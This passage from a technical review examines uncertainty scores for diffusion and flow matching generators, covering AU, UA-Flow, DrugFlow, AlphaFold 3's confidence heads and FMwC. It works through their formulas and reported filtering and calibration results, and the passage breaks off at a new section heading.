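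Suppose the fine detail in a pixel varies with standard deviation $s$ across the plausible images, the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and both are Gaussian. The variance of the exact noise prediction is then $1/(1+s^2/\sigma^2)^2$. For a smooth patch of sky with $s=0$, the network can identify all of the noise, and the variance is 1. For a textured patch with $s=\sigma$, it can't separate the noise from the texture, and the variance falls to 0.25, while the endpoint variance rises from 0 to $\sigma^2/2$. The two papers' formulas agree with this. De Vita and Belagiannis argue that AU approximates the curvature of the log density, and in Zhang and colleagues' formula, the endpoint covariance falls as that curvature rises.

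Forks can instead raise AU. In the two-point example at $t=0.9$, an estimate of +1 gives a variance of 1. If the estimate is 0, halfway between the two valid items, small differences in the added noise make the exact model switch between −1 and +1, and the variance rises to about 60. A high AU can therefore mean either that the network has identified what belongs in a patch or that its estimate lies between two possible versions of it.

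The experiments are just as ambiguous about whether high AU marks errors. When De Vita and Belagiannis added noise to real images and had the network restore them, removing the pixels with the highest AU lowered the remaining error more than removing pixels at random, so high AU did mark errors in that test. But when they steered generation by changing the most uncertain pixels to increase their AU, the images improved. FID fell from 24.16 to 23.21 on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, and by about 1 in each of the other four settings.

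Filtering images by AU made little difference to FID. De Vita and Belagiannis generated 60,000 images and used AU to choose 50,000 to keep. On ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, the FID was 7.88, compared with 8.21 for a random selection. In their five other comparisons, the gain was 0.1 or less. They say they kept the images with the highest uncertainty, although they present the method as a way to remove poor images.

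Jazbec and colleagues applied the same filtering test to AU as to their own score, keeping the least uncertain images. On ADM the FID was 11.39, slightly worse than the 11.31 for a random selection, and on UViT it was 9.20, better than the random 9.46. Precision improved by less than one percentage point on UViT and not at all on ADM. The gains are so small, and the direction of the effect changes from test to test, that a user would need a set of checked images from the same model to find out which end of the ranking to discard.

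## Training a head to predict variance or error

Nothing in the definition of De Vita and Belagiannis's score ties a high value to an error, so it was unclear which end of the ranking to discard. Training can create that link by teaching a head, a small extra output of the network, to predict how large the network's errors are. The head adds very little computation to a run. The meaning of its score depends on the training target. Researchers have used the error in each velocity, the error in the finished output, and the spread of repeated dropout runs.

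### A variance for every number

Lao Beyer and Karaman build UA-Flow by adding a head to a trained flow matching model and training it further. For every number in the state, the network then outputs a velocity $v$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The loss comes from a Gaussian likelihood:

$$\frac{(v-u)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\sigma,$$

where $u$ is the correct velocity. The first term is large when $\sigma$ is too small for the actual errors, and the second keeps $\sigma$ from growing without limit. If the squared error averages 0.04 in some situation, the loss is lowest at $\sigma = 0.2$. The head therefore learns to predict the squared error, and nobody has to label any outputs as good or bad.

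UA-Flow's variance is meant to measure the gap between the learned velocity and the exact one, so it should be zero for a perfect model. But the training target $x_1 - x_0$ equals the exact velocity only on average. The model can still learn the correct velocity from this target, but the variance it learns also includes the target's spread around the exact velocity.

At the fork in the two-point example, halfway through at state 0, the endpoint is −1 or +1, so the training target is −2 or +2, while the exact velocity is 0. Suppose the network predicts 0.1. Its squared error is 0.01, but measured against the targets it averages $(1.9^2 + 2.1^2)/2 = 4.01$. A head trained on these targets would learn 4.01, and it would still learn 4 if the network were perfect, because the targets themselves have variance 4. In general, the variance of the targets equals the endpoint variance divided by $(1-t)^2$.

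Lao Beyer and Karaman remove this spread by adding a correction to the squared error:

$$U = \hat u(x_t)^2 - u(x_t \mid x_1)^2.$$

Here $u(x_t \mid x_1)$ is the target for the pair, and $\hat u(x_t)$ is an estimate of the exact velocity. In the example, the correction is $0^2 - 2^2 = -4$ for both endpoints, which leaves the true squared error of 0.01.

The estimate comes from the mini-batch, the group of $B$ training items that the network processes together. With the straight-line mix, it is

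$$\hat u(x_t) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_b\,\frac{x^{(b)} - x_t}{1-t}.$$

The weights $w_b$ add up to 1 and follow the same rule as in Bertrand and colleagues' formula for the exact velocity, but use the mini-batch instead of the full training set. A small batch gives a poor estimate. Early in the run on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, a batch of 2 recovered 17% of the correction that a pool of 65,536 images gave, and a batch of 1,024 recovered 78%.

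The correction is large only in the first tenth of the run, where its average size was 0.579. It fell to 0.015 in the second tenth and was practically zero after that, because the exact velocity then points at a single training image and there is no spread left to subtract. For the last 80% of the run, any departure from that image therefore counts as an error for the head, even though the model needs such departures to generate new images. The head probably learns something close to endpoint variance over that stretch, despite the correction.

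An experiment without the correction supports this reading. Discarding the most uncertain half of the images lowered the FID by 2.36 with the correction and by 2.21 without it, so the correction contributed little to the ranking.

### Adding up the variance along the trajectory

To get a variance for the finished image, Lao Beyer and Karaman start from zero at the seed and update each element $i$ of the state as the trajectory advances:

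$$\mathrm{Var}(x_{t+\Delta t})_i = \mathrm{Var}(x_t)_i + \sigma_i^2\,\Delta t^2 + 2\,\Delta t\,J_{ii}\,\mathrm{Var}(x_t)_i.$$

The second term adds the uncertainty of the current velocity. The third uses the diagonal of the Jacobian to account for nearby trajectories spreading apart or converging. A single random-sign probe is enough to estimate the diagonal, and using more hardly changed the filtering results. Leaving out the third term gave the worst filtering results of the variants tested.

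The rule treats the velocity errors at successive steps as independent, so they mostly cancel, as they do when dropout draws a new mask at every step. Suppose the Jacobian term is zero and the velocity variance is always 1. Updating at each of 50 steps then gives an endpoint variance of $50 \times 0.02^2 = 0.02$, while 100 steps give 0.01, even though the model is equally uncertain in both cases. Scores are therefore comparable only when they are computed with the same number of steps.

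An error in the velocity is likely to persist from one step to the next, because the network receives nearly the same input. A constant error with variance 1 would add variance 1 to the endpoint, so the rule may understate the uncertainty by a large factor.

A calibration test suggests that UA-Flow's predicted intervals are too narrow. Lao Beyer and Karaman mixed real images with noise up to a time $t$, let the model finish them, and checked whether the original values fell inside the predicted 95% intervals. The share that did, calculated from their reported Brier scores, was about 47% when the model started from $t=0.5$, 64% from $t=0.7$ and 89% from $t=0.9$. For their flow matching version of BayesDiff, which uses the same propagation rule, practically no original values fell inside. After they rescaled UA-Flow's variances using 500 other images, its share was about 95%. A user who wants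 error bars rather than a ranking therefore needs this rescaling.

The rule also ignores correlations between elements. If 100 pixels all change together at a fork, each diagonal entry shows only a hundredth of the growth in that shared direction. On CIFAR-10, Lao Beyer and Karaman instead drew random velocities from the predicted distribution at every step, ran several trajectories this way, and measured the spread of the results in CLIP features. The score's correlation with distance from real images rose from 0.24 to 0.35, so the single-trajectory rule had lost some of the useful information the head had learned.

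### What UA-Flow's score picks out

In the filtering test, Lao Beyer and Karaman generated 100,000 images per dataset and removed up to half of them, starting with the most uncertain. On ImageNet, precision rose, recall fell and FID improved. At 256 by 256 pixels, FID improved by 2.36 from about 23, a modest gain for discarding half the images. Filtering with De Vita and Belagiannis's AU score lowered recall without significantly improving precision.

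On CIFAR-10, UA-Flow's filtering also raised precision but worsened FID. The unfiltered model already had an FID of about 2.1, so the benefit of removing weak images was smaller than the harm from losing variety.

UA-Flow also gives a variance for each part of an image. To test these variances, Lao Beyer and Karaman cut the generated images into small patches and measured how far each one was from similar patches of real images. The table shows the Spearman correlation between a patch's uncertainty and this distance.

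| Dataset | UA-Flow | BayesDiff | AU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.61 | 0.51 | −0.57 |
| ImageNet, 128 pixels | 0.46 | 0.13 | −0.32 |
| ImageNet, 256 pixels | 0.54 | 0.18 | −0.47 |

AU is informative even though it looks like the worst of the three, because its correlation is consistently negative. With its sign reversed, AU would come fairly close to UA-Flow and beat BayesDiff on all three datasets. The negative sign makes sense because AU tends to be highest in smooth patches.

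That explanation also makes UA-Flow's result less impressive. Textured patches probably also lie farther from their nearest real match, so any score that rises with texture would correlate with this distance, even if the texture contains no mistake. Comparing UA-Flow with a simple measure of patch contrast would show how much of the 0.54 comes from texture.

Lao Beyer and Karaman also looked at the most and least uncertain of 1,000 generated images of hens. The least uncertain were mostly close-ups of the head and body against simple backgrounds. The most uncertain had more distortions and clutter, but also more varied poses and settings. The filter might therefore discard images that a user wants, such as a hen in an unusual pose.

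The score is easier to judge when outputs are clearly right or wrong. In a checkerboard test, a small UA-Flow model had to place points inside certain squares, and 95.7% landed there. After Lao Beyer and Karaman removed the most uncertain 10%, the share rose to 99.4%, so the filter caught about 87% of the bad points. In a simulated robot task, they stopped a run whenever the uncertainty of the planned movement exceeded a threshold. A strict threshold stopped 88% of runs, and the success rate rose from 62.7% for all runs to 91.0% for those that remained. A looser threshold stopped 29% and raised the success rate only to 66.8%.

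### Steering toward low uncertainty

A user can try to avoid generating uncertain images instead of discarding them afterwards. Lao Beyer and Karaman compute the direction in which a small change to the state would lower the predicted variance, and add a term in that direction to the velocity. They tried several strengths for this term, and the table gives the one with the lowest FID in each setting. The third setting also uses ordinary guidance toward the requested class.

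| Setting | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.13 → 2.43 | 0.657 → 0.659 | 0.629 → 0.625 |
| ImageNet, 256 pixels | 23.14 → 18.79 | 0.500 → 0.529 | 0.662 → 0.636 |
| ImageNet, 256 pixels, with ordinary guidance | 5.34 → 5.00 | 0.713 → 0.728 | 0.550 → 0.539 |

Precision rises and recall falls in every setting. The pictures look more typical of their class and have simpler backgrounds, much like the pictures kept by filtering. Ordinary guidance also trades recall for precision and had a much larger effect on FID, so the push is best seen as an addition to ordinary guidance.

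Lao Beyer and Karaman also use the variance to set the strength of ordinary guidance. At each step, they choose the strength that minimizes the predicted variance of the guided velocity, up to a limit. This adaptive method reached a best FID of 4.30, compared with 4.48 for the best fixed strength. The correction term mattered here, since without it the adaptive method reached 4.67 and the best fixed strength 4.53.

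### DrugFlow: an uncertainty for each atom

*Multi-Domain Distribution Learning for De Novo Drug Design* (Schneuing, Igashov et al., 2025) trains a similar head in DrugFlow, a model that designs drug molecules to fit the pocket of a given protein. DrugFlow uses flow matching for atom positions and a separate random process for atom and bond types. The head covers only the positions and outputs one $\sigma$ for each atom.

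They use no correction term, so the head learns the natural spread of the targets along with the model's errors. The uncertainty of a finished atom is

$$\sqrt{\int_0^1 \sigma^2\,dt}.$$

With a velocity variance of 1, this gives 1 for any number of steps, so it avoids the step-count problem in UA-Flow's rule. But it has no Jacobian term, so an early error counts as much as a late one, even if the rest of the trajectory would have corrected it.

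Schneuing and colleagues found that uncertainty tended to be high for molecules with unusual bond lengths or angles, and for atoms that clashed with the protein by sitting too close to its atoms. A molecule's average uncertainty over its atoms also correlated strongly with its size and with its docking efficiency, an estimate of binding strength per atom. The link with clashes is the most useful result, because a clash is a real fault in an individual output. Because of the link with size, a chemist who ranked molecules of different sizes by uncertainty might mostly be sorting them by size. In these tests, the researchers did not discard the uncertain molecules to see whether the remaining ones were better.

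Most of the uncertainty values lie between 0.85 and 0.92. One likely reason is that Schneuing and colleagues add the term $5(\sigma^2-1)^2$ to the loss to stabilize training, which pulls every variance toward 1. By the author's calculation, an atom with an average squared error of 0.1 per coordinate would get a variance of 0.84, and one with an error of 0.5 would get 0.93. A fivefold difference in error becomes a difference of about 10% in predicted variance. The values can still rank atoms by error, but they can't serve as error bars.

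### AlphaFold 3: learning the error of finished outputs

A head can also learn to predict the error of the finished output if there is a correct answer to compare it with. Protein structures often have one, because laboratories have measured the positions of their atoms. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, is a diffusion model that takes the chemical composition of a group of molecules, such as a protein and a drug, and generates the positions of all their atoms.

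Ordinary diffusion training handles one noise level at a time, so it never produces a finished structure whose error could be measured. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, solve this by generating complete structures during training:

1. Run the diffusion process from noise to a finished structure, with larger steps than usual to save computation. They call this a mini-rollout.
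2. Match the result to the measured structure. If the complex contains several identical chains, choose the pairing of copies that fits.
3. Calculate how far the generated structure is from the measured one.
4. Train the confidence head to predict these errors from the network's internal description of the molecules.

Schneuing and colleagues point out that training on complete runs takes a lot of computation, and that DrugFlow avoids these runs by learning from single steps. But AlphaFold 3's head, which is trained on complete runs, learns from the error that users care about and needs no rule for carrying uncertainty from step to step.

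The head's best-known output is pLDDT, a number from 0 to 100 for each atom. It predicts the structure's score on lDDT, an existing accuracy measure based on whether distances to nearby atoms are right. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* (2021) explains that pLDDT therefore describes local confidence, such as confidence within a single domain (a compact section of a protein). Two domains of a protein can each be accurate and have a high pLDDT even if the model has put them in the wrong positions relative to each other.

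The predicted aligned error (PAE) covers this case by estimating, for each pair of positions in the complex, the error in one position when the predicted and real structures are lined up at the other. For the misplaced domains, the PAE should be low within each domain and high between them. To judge whether a drug sits in the right part of a protein, a user needs the PAE between the two, because the protein's pLDDT can be high even when the drug is misplaced.

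AlphaFold 3 normally generates 25 structures, five from each of five random seeds, and returns the one with the highest confidence. Abramson and colleagues rank the structures by two summary scores, pTM for the overall structure and ipTM for the interfaces between chains, and penalize clashing atoms. The head scores each structure from a single run, but most of the published accuracy figures depend on choosing among several structures.

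When Abramson and colleagues tested their model on placing small molecules on proteins, they also divided a structure's ranking score by 100 if the small molecule clashed with the protein or was a mirror image of the right form. Mirror-image errors still appeared in 4.4% of the results. A program can detect such errors exactly, so it makes sense to check for them directly instead of relying on a learned score.

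### How well AlphaFold 3's confidence works

Abramson and colleagues tested the scores on structures released after the training cutoff. Interface accuracy rose with ipTM, and the accuracy of individual chains rose with pLDDT. In one complex, PAE was low for chain pairs the model had placed correctly and highest for pairs it had placed wrongly.

The head also helps detect a typical failure of generative models. Some parts of proteins have no fixed shape, and AlphaFold 3 sometimes generates a plausible, compact structure for them. Abramson and colleagues report that these regions usually get very low confidence. This makes the score more useful than appearance for spotting the error, since the false structure can look as orderly as a correct one.

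Most of this evidence comes from comparing different complexes, some of which are much harder to predict than others. A score that works well for that could still be bad at picking the best of several structures for the same complex. The best evidence that a score can pick well comes from antibodies bound to their targets. The top-ranked structures kept improving as Abramson and colleagues increased the number of seeds from 5 to 1,000, so the ranking must have been selecting better structures from the larger pool. Predictions for most other kinds of molecules did not improve as much.

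*Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes* (2026) examines where this ranking goes wrong. Several groups have tried to improve ipTM by changing the formula that computes it from the PAE. The 2026 evaluation also computes the scores from the true errors instead of the predicted ones, to show how much depends on predicting the PAE accurately. If the ranking is good with the true errors but poor with the predicted ones, the fault lies in the head's predictions, and a new formula that uses the same predictions can improve the ranking only to a limited extent.

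Such a head is harder to train for a model that generates photographs, because a generated photograph has no measured original. Instead, a user can train the head on the results of checks. A chemist with DFT results for a few thousand generated crystals could train a head to predict which ones will fail, much as probes on language models learn from texts labeled true or false. Such a head could also learn to recognize errors that the generator treats as normal, which a variance head trained only on the generator's own data cannot do.

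### Imitating dropout

When no checks are available, a head can learn to predict another uncertainty score that takes more computation. In *FoMo-X*, Klüttermann, Katzke and colleagues (2026) did this for a network that finds outliers in tables of data. The network isn't a generator, but the method doesn't depend on that. They ran it ten times with dropout on each training example and measured the spread of its answers. They then trained a small head to predict the logarithm of this spread from the internal values of a single ordinary run. The original network stayed fixed, so its answers didn't change.

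On synthetic data, the head's ranking correlated with dropout's at about 0.99. On most of the 47 real datasets, the correlation was at least 0.90, although the head had trained only on synthetic data. The head added less than 1% to the running time.

This shows that one run can contain nearly all the information in ten dropout runs, but the head also reproduces dropout's faults. If dropout gives the same uncertainty in a gap in the data as elsewhere, as in Djupskås and colleagues' experiments, a head that imitates it perfectly will too. Imitating an ensemble might be more worthwhile for a generator, because the evidence for ensembles is better and replacing one would save more.

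### Choosing a training target

| Training target | What it requires | Result for a perfect model at a fork | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the velocity | The generator's own training data | High, unless a correction removes the natural spread | Treats faults in the training data as correct |
| Error in the finished output | A right answer or a check for each training output | Low if every valid output counts as correct, high if only one does | May fail on outputs unlike the checked ones |
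| Spread of dropout runs | Repeated runs during training | Usually above zero, because switching off units changes the output | Copies dropout's mistakes |

The error of the finished output is the best training target for discarding bad outputs when enough checks exist, because it is the only one of these targets that measures quality directly. The velocity error is easier to obtain and gives a map of the output as well as a score, but its link to quality needs testing on each kind of data.

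A head that learns from known results can fail badly on other kinds of data. Klüttermann and colleagues trained a head to predict how well their outlier detector would perform on a whole dataset. Its predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with actual performance on synthetic data, but −0.01 on real datasets. A chemist who trains a head on checked oxides should therefore test it on a held-out family of crystals, such as nitrides, before using it to rank new materials.

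## Propagating learned noise through the network

A head that imitates dropout learns to guess how much a network's answer would vary if its parts changed at random. Flow Matching with Confidence (FMwC), which De Kruiff and colleagues introduced in May 2026, instead calculates that variation layer by layer during one ordinary run. It trains a flow matching model with random noise on the weights. When the model generates, FMwC computes the variance that the noise would have caused, without drawing any noise.

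### Noise that depends on the input

The noise is a form of dropout. Earlier researchers had replaced the on-off switching of units with Gaussian noise of a fixed size. *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (Kingma, Salimans and Welling, 2015) generalized this method and allowed the size to be learned during training. Each weight has a mean $\theta$ and a variance $\alpha\theta^2$, where $\alpha$ is learned. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each weight's standard deviation is about 32% of the magnitude of its mean, so a weight with mean −2 has a standard deviation of 0.63 and a weight with mean 1 has one of 0.32.

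In that version, $\alpha$ doesn't depend on the input. *BARNN* (Coscia, Welling and colleagues, 2025) added a small network that computes the noise level from the input, a method known as variational adaptive dropout. FMwC attaches such a network to each layer that has noisy weights. The network has two layers and computes $\alpha$ from the time $t$ and the average activations of the layer it is attached to. The same weight can therefore be noisy at one point of a trajectory and almost fixed at another.

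The meaning of $\alpha$ varies between papers and even within one. In BARNN, $\alpha$ scales both the mean and the noise of a weight. De Kruiff and colleagues first define the variance of a weight as $\alpha^2\theta^2$, but their layer rule and penalty are correct only if it is $\alpha\theta^2$, so the variance is $\alpha\theta^2$ here.

### What the training rewards

At each training step, the program draws random weights $\omega$ and adjusts the model to reduce

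$$\|v_\omega(x_t,t)-(x_1-x_0)\|^2+\beta\sum_l\left[\frac{\alpha_l+1}{c}+\ln\frac{c}{\alpha_l}-1\right].$$

The first term is the usual flow matching error. The second is a penalty that pulls the noise level $\alpha_l$ of each layer toward a preset value $c = p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is a dropout rate. With $p=0.3$, the bracket has a minimum of 2.33 at $\alpha = 0.43$ and rises to 3.74 if $\alpha$ is ten times smaller. Without the penalty, training would remove the noise, because noise makes the fit worse. De Kruiff and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001.

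They use this trade-off to explain why the variance should be high at forks. In their account, a smaller $\alpha$ reduces the penalty but worsens the fit, so training raises $\alpha$ where the velocity is hard to fit. Their formula implies the opposite, that the penalty grows as $\alpha$ falls below $c$ and that less noise improves the fit.

The average squared error is exactly the squared error of the mean velocity plus the variance that the noise adds. The noise level affects the first term only indirectly, by shifting the mean a little in nonlinear layers. A large error at some state therefore doesn't directly push $\alpha$ up there during training. UA-Flow's loss, by contrast, rewards a predicted variance that matches the size of the error.

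The value of $\alpha$ does depend on sensitivity. In a model with a single $\alpha$, sensitivity is $S$, the velocity variance that one unit of $\alpha$ causes at a given state. By the author's calculation, fit and penalty balance at $\alpha = \beta/(S+\beta/c)$, and the resulting variance is $\alpha S$. With the values above, a state with $S=0.01$ gets an $\alpha$ of 0.081 and a variance of 0.00081, while a state with $S=1$ gets an $\alpha$ of 0.001 and a variance of 0.00100. The second state is a hundred times as sensitive, but its variance is only 23% higher.

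So in this simplified case, perfectly trained small networks would even out the differences in variance that the score relies on. Real networks won't reach the optimum everywhere, so the variance can differ more between states. But the training objective gives little reason to expect a high variance to mean a large error, so evidence for the score has to come from experiments.

### From layer to layer

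Consider a unit that adds up inputs with means $m_j$ and variances $s_j^2$, using weights with means $\theta_j$. If everything is independent, its output has

$$\text{mean}=\sum_j\theta_j m_j,\qquad \text{variance}=\sum_j\theta_j^2\left[\alpha m_j^2+(1+\alpha)s_j^2\right].$$

The $\alpha m_j^2$ part is new variance from this layer's own weights. The rest is variance from earlier layers, slightly enlarged.

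Suppose the weights are 1 and −2, the input means are 0.5 and 1, the input variances are 0.01 and 0.04, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The output mean is $0.5 - 2 = -1.5$. The new variance is $0.1 \times (0.25 + 4) = 0.425$, and the earlier variance contributes $1.1 \times (0.01 + 0.16) = 0.187$, for a total of 0.612. With the other definition of $\alpha$, the total would be 0.214, so implementers need to know which definition applies.

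Between these layers, a network applies nonlinear functions, which need their own rule. The simplest rule replaces the function with its tangent at the mean input and multiplies the variance by the slope squared. The resulting estimate can be wrong. For example, suppose the input to a ReLU, a common function that sets negative inputs to zero, has mean −1.5 and variance 0.612. The ReLU's slope at −1.5 is 0, so the rule gives an output variance of zero. But the input is positive about 3% of the time, and the true output variance is about 0.004.

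De Kruiff and colleagues instead evaluate the function at ten chosen points around the mean and take a weighted average. This made no difference to how well the score worked on their smallest test problem, but that network has only three layers. Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) found in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* that the rule matters in large image classifiers. They measured the share of CIFAR-100 photographs that a classifier could label with a 1% error rate if it could decline the rest. This share was 51.3% with tangents, 52.8% when they ignored the uncertainty in the weights, and 56.9% with more exact rules and a correction fitted on held-out data.

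The correction is necessary because the independence assumption is wrong, and its errors build up with depth. If two inputs each have variance 1 and always move together, their sum has variance 4 and their difference has variance 0, but the layer rule (with fixed weights) gives 2 for both. Tracking the correlations is impractical. Wieczorek and colleagues estimate that it would take between a thousand and a hundred thousand times as much memory for a typical transformer. FMwC has no such correction, which could become a problem in larger generators.

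The idea of replacing repeated dropout runs with a calculation is older. Postels, Ferroni and colleagues (2019), in *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation*, applied it to networks that label images and estimate depth. They expected the variance to be useful because a network that trains with noise learns to compensate for it on the training data but not on unfamiliar inputs, so the noise should have more effect there. In their test on a noisy sine curve, the computed uncertainty grew outside the range of the training data. This is less useful for a generator, because a trajectory can pass through familiar states and still end in a bad output.

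### Reading the trajectory

At each generation step, FMwC moves the state along the mean velocity and records the variance of that velocity. The variance does not affect the path or carry over to the next step. The recorded variances describe how strongly the weight noise would have disturbed each step. They do not estimate how much the finished output would vary, which UA-Flow's propagation rule tries to do.

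To rank outputs, a user has to turn the list into one number. De Kruiff and colleagues try three ways that need no labels:

- the standard deviation at the last step
- the standard deviation added up over the whole run
- the sum over the late steps divided by the sum over the early steps

Ranking outputs by total uncertainty can reverse the order given by the late-to-early ratio. Suppose the standard deviation falls steadily from 1.0 to 0.2 for one output and from 0.5 to 0.4 for another. The first has the higher total, but the second has the higher ratio because its uncertainty falls proportionally less.

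The ratio is the most promising of the three because it should distinguish trajectories that settle on one of several valid outputs from those that get stuck between two. Variance should start high and end low in the first case, but stay high to the end in the second. Totaling the variance over the run penalizes both, a problem that also affects other within-model signals.

When some outputs are labeled, a user can instead train a small classifier to predict failure from the full list. De Kruiff and colleagues use logistic regression and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees.

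### Does the score find the right outputs?

The score was tested on three generators. The first, a checkerboard model, places points in a plane, and a point outside the correct squares is a failure. The second draws handwritten digits in the style of the MNIST dataset, and an image is a failure if a separate classifier doesn't recognize the requested digit. The third is a version of FlowMM, an existing crystal generator. Here the target is good outputs instead of failures, and an output is good if the crystal's energy is less than 0.1 electronvolts per atom above the stability threshold.

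The learned noise did not worsen the generators' output. The share of misplaced points fell from 5.9% to 4.6%, the FID for digits improved from 5.17 to 4.22, and the average energy of the crystals stayed the same. Ordinary dropout, by contrast, raised the share of misplaced points to 7.5%.

The table shows the AUPRC of each score.

| Score | Trajectories | Checkerboard | MNIST | Crystals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
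| Random order | 1 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Ensemble | 5 | 0.55 | 0.11 | not run |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 5 | 0.60 | 0.08 | not run |
| FMwC, spread of five noisy runs | 5 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| FMwC, last step | 1 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| FMwC, whole run | 1 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| FMwC, late-to-early ratio | 1 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| FMwC, logistic regression | 1 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| FMwC, gradient boosting | 1 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

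On the checkerboard, the late-to-early ratio matches the ensemble with a fifth as many trajectories. The comparison may be a little unfair to FMwC, because the random-order figure is the ordinary model's failure rate and FMwC makes fewer errors. If the researchers scored each method on its own outputs, chance level would be about 0.05 for FMwC and 0.075 for dropout.

On MNIST, no label-free FMwC score beats the stated chance level, while the ensemble reaches almost three times that level. The values of 0.02 look worse than chance, but they need careful interpretation because the area under the precision-recall curve has a minimum above zero. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues, 2012) showed that some combinations of precision and recall are impossible, and that which ones depends only on the share of the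 target class. If 400 of 10,000 images are failures and a score ranks all of them last, precision rises from nearly 0 to 0.04 as the failures are included, and the area is about 0.02.

The FMwC model probably generated fewer unrecognizable digits than the ordinary model did, so that an AUPRC of 0.02 is close to its own chance level. Otherwise, 0.02 would mean an almost perfectly reversed ranking. That is unlikely, because the logistic regression could have corrected the reversal and would have scored far above 0.09.

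The five noisy runs draw weights from the learned distribution, so they don't depend on the layer rule or on any choice of readout. They still do no better than 0.04 on MNIST, which suggests that the learned noise itself doesn't make the bad digits vary more than the good ones. The ensemble's 0.11 might understate how useful disagreement can be, because it compares raw pixels rather than features.

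The crystal results come from a single training run and 2,500 structures, of which about 75 met the target. The label-free score had an AUPRC of 0.03 or 0.04 against a chance level of 0.03, which is no evidence that it works. Without ensemble or dropout results, we don't know whether disagreement between predictions would do better.

De Kruiff and colleagues conclude that filtering with one trajectory matches an ensemble. For the label-free scores, this holds only on the checkerboard.

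The supervised classifiers do better everywhere, and on crystals they reach twice the chance level, so the list of variances contains some information about quality. But the classifiers were trained with labels, which the ensemble score did not use. A fair comparison would train the same kind of classifier on the ensemble's outputs, or on the single finished output without the variances. On the checkerboard, a classifier given only the final coordinates could learn where the squares are and would hardly need a confidence score.

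The crystal labels come from UMA, a machine-learned energy model, in one calculation per structure. A chemist who has UMA can run it on every crystal instead of training a classifier to predict its output. The classifier would be worth having if it could predict DFT results, but that would require training it on DFT results.

### What the link to divergence implies

The variance correlates much more strongly with the magnitude of the velocity field's divergence for some generators than for others. The table gives the Spearman correlations that de Kruiff and colleagues measured, first across outputs at a single step and then after summing both quantities over the run.

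| Generator | Single step, average | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| MNIST | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Crystals | 0.87 | 0.96 |

They take this as evidence that their score is a within-model signal. One would expect this kind of link from a measure of sensitivity, because noise in an early layer shifts the values that later layers receive, and the shift has more effect where the velocity changes steeply. Seij and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their score for molecules.

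The link doesn't show that the score marks forks, because the magnitude leaves out the sign. Halfway through the run in the two-point example, the divergence is +2 at the fork and about −1.7 at state 1, where the outcome is practically settled. A score that followed the magnitude would indicate almost equal uncertainty at both states, although the endpoint variance is 1.00 at the fork and 0.07 at state 1.

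In larger models, this could reverse the interpretation. *Uncertainty in a Single Pass* notes that the divergence is negative on average, because the flow squeezes widely scattered noise into a much smaller set of data. Where the divergence is negative, a larger magnitude means a smaller endpoint variance. A high FMwC variance might therefore often occur at a state whose outcome is already clear. De Kruiff and colleagues could settle the question by reporting the correlation with the signed divergence.

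The correlation of 0.96 for crystals may also arise because crystals differ in their number of atoms, and both the divergence and the total variance are sums that tend to grow with that number. DrugFlow's uncertainty had the same problem with molecule size. Correlations are lower for points in a plane and for MNIST images, where all samples within each dataset have the same number of dimensions. Comparing only crystals with the same number of atoms would show how much of the 0.96 remains.

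The crystal model has the strongest link to divergence of the three models, but its label-free scores perform at chance, so a strong link does not guarantee a good filter.

De Kruiff and colleagues also estimate that one FMwC run is as informative about the divergence as roughly 13 random-sign probes of Hutchinson's estimator, but their own figures make this doubtful. They list 500 probes as having a single-step correlation of only 0.868 with a many-probe reference, although two such precise estimates should agree almost perfectly. All four correlations they list for 500 probes match, after rounding, those they report for FMwC's variance, so the list probably compares FMwC's variance with the probe estimates rather than the probe estimates with the reference.

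If so, a single probe per step measures the summed divergence well, since the correlation over the whole run is 0.947 with one probe per step and 0.955 with 500. Someone with an ordinary crystal generator could probably use one probe per step to get nearly the same ranking as FMwC's whole-run score, without retraining.

### Editing crystals and changing the steps

Researchers can also use the list of variances to choose when to intervene in a run. De Kruiff and colleagues edited crystals by going back to the step with the highest variance, adding noise there and running the model to the end again. They could add the noise to the atom types, the atom positions or everything. An edit meant to change the composition counted as a success if the composition changed, the atoms moved noticeably and the energy fell below that of the original crystal. For an edit meant to change the structure, the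 composition had to stay the same.

Over 50 crystals with 20 attempts each, this raised the share of successful edits by 6 to 17 percentage points compared with going back to a random step. The advantage was largest when the edit had to change or preserve the composition. This is better evidence for the signal than the filtering results on crystals, because knowing when a structure takes shape is useful even if the variance can't be used to separate good crystals from bad ones. But a random step is a weak baseline. If most crystals take shape at about the same time, one fixed step chosen in advance might work as well, and the experiment didn't test that.

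The variance can also guide the choice of time steps. With five steps, this adaptive method reduced the share of misplaced points from 11.0% to 9.6% and improved the FID for MNIST from 12.7 to 7.6. For crystals, 30 adaptive steps gave about as many near-stable structures as 50 ordinary ones.

The method behind these results keeps all steps the same length, although De Kruiff and colleagues describe it as spending more steps where the flow is uncertain. Late in the run, it slows down any component of the state whose standard deviation is above its own running average. If the standard deviation is 0.3 and the average is 0.2, the excess is 50%, and with a damping factor of 0.4 the velocity falls by 20%. An earlier version that varied the step length improved results on the checkerboard and MNIST but made the crystals worse, because it concentrated steps around an early peak in variance that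 had little to do with crystal quality.

FMwC's quoted gains are also relative to an ordinary flow matching model, so some of the improvement on MNIST may come from training with noise, which had already improved the FID at the normal number of steps.

### Ranking without calibration

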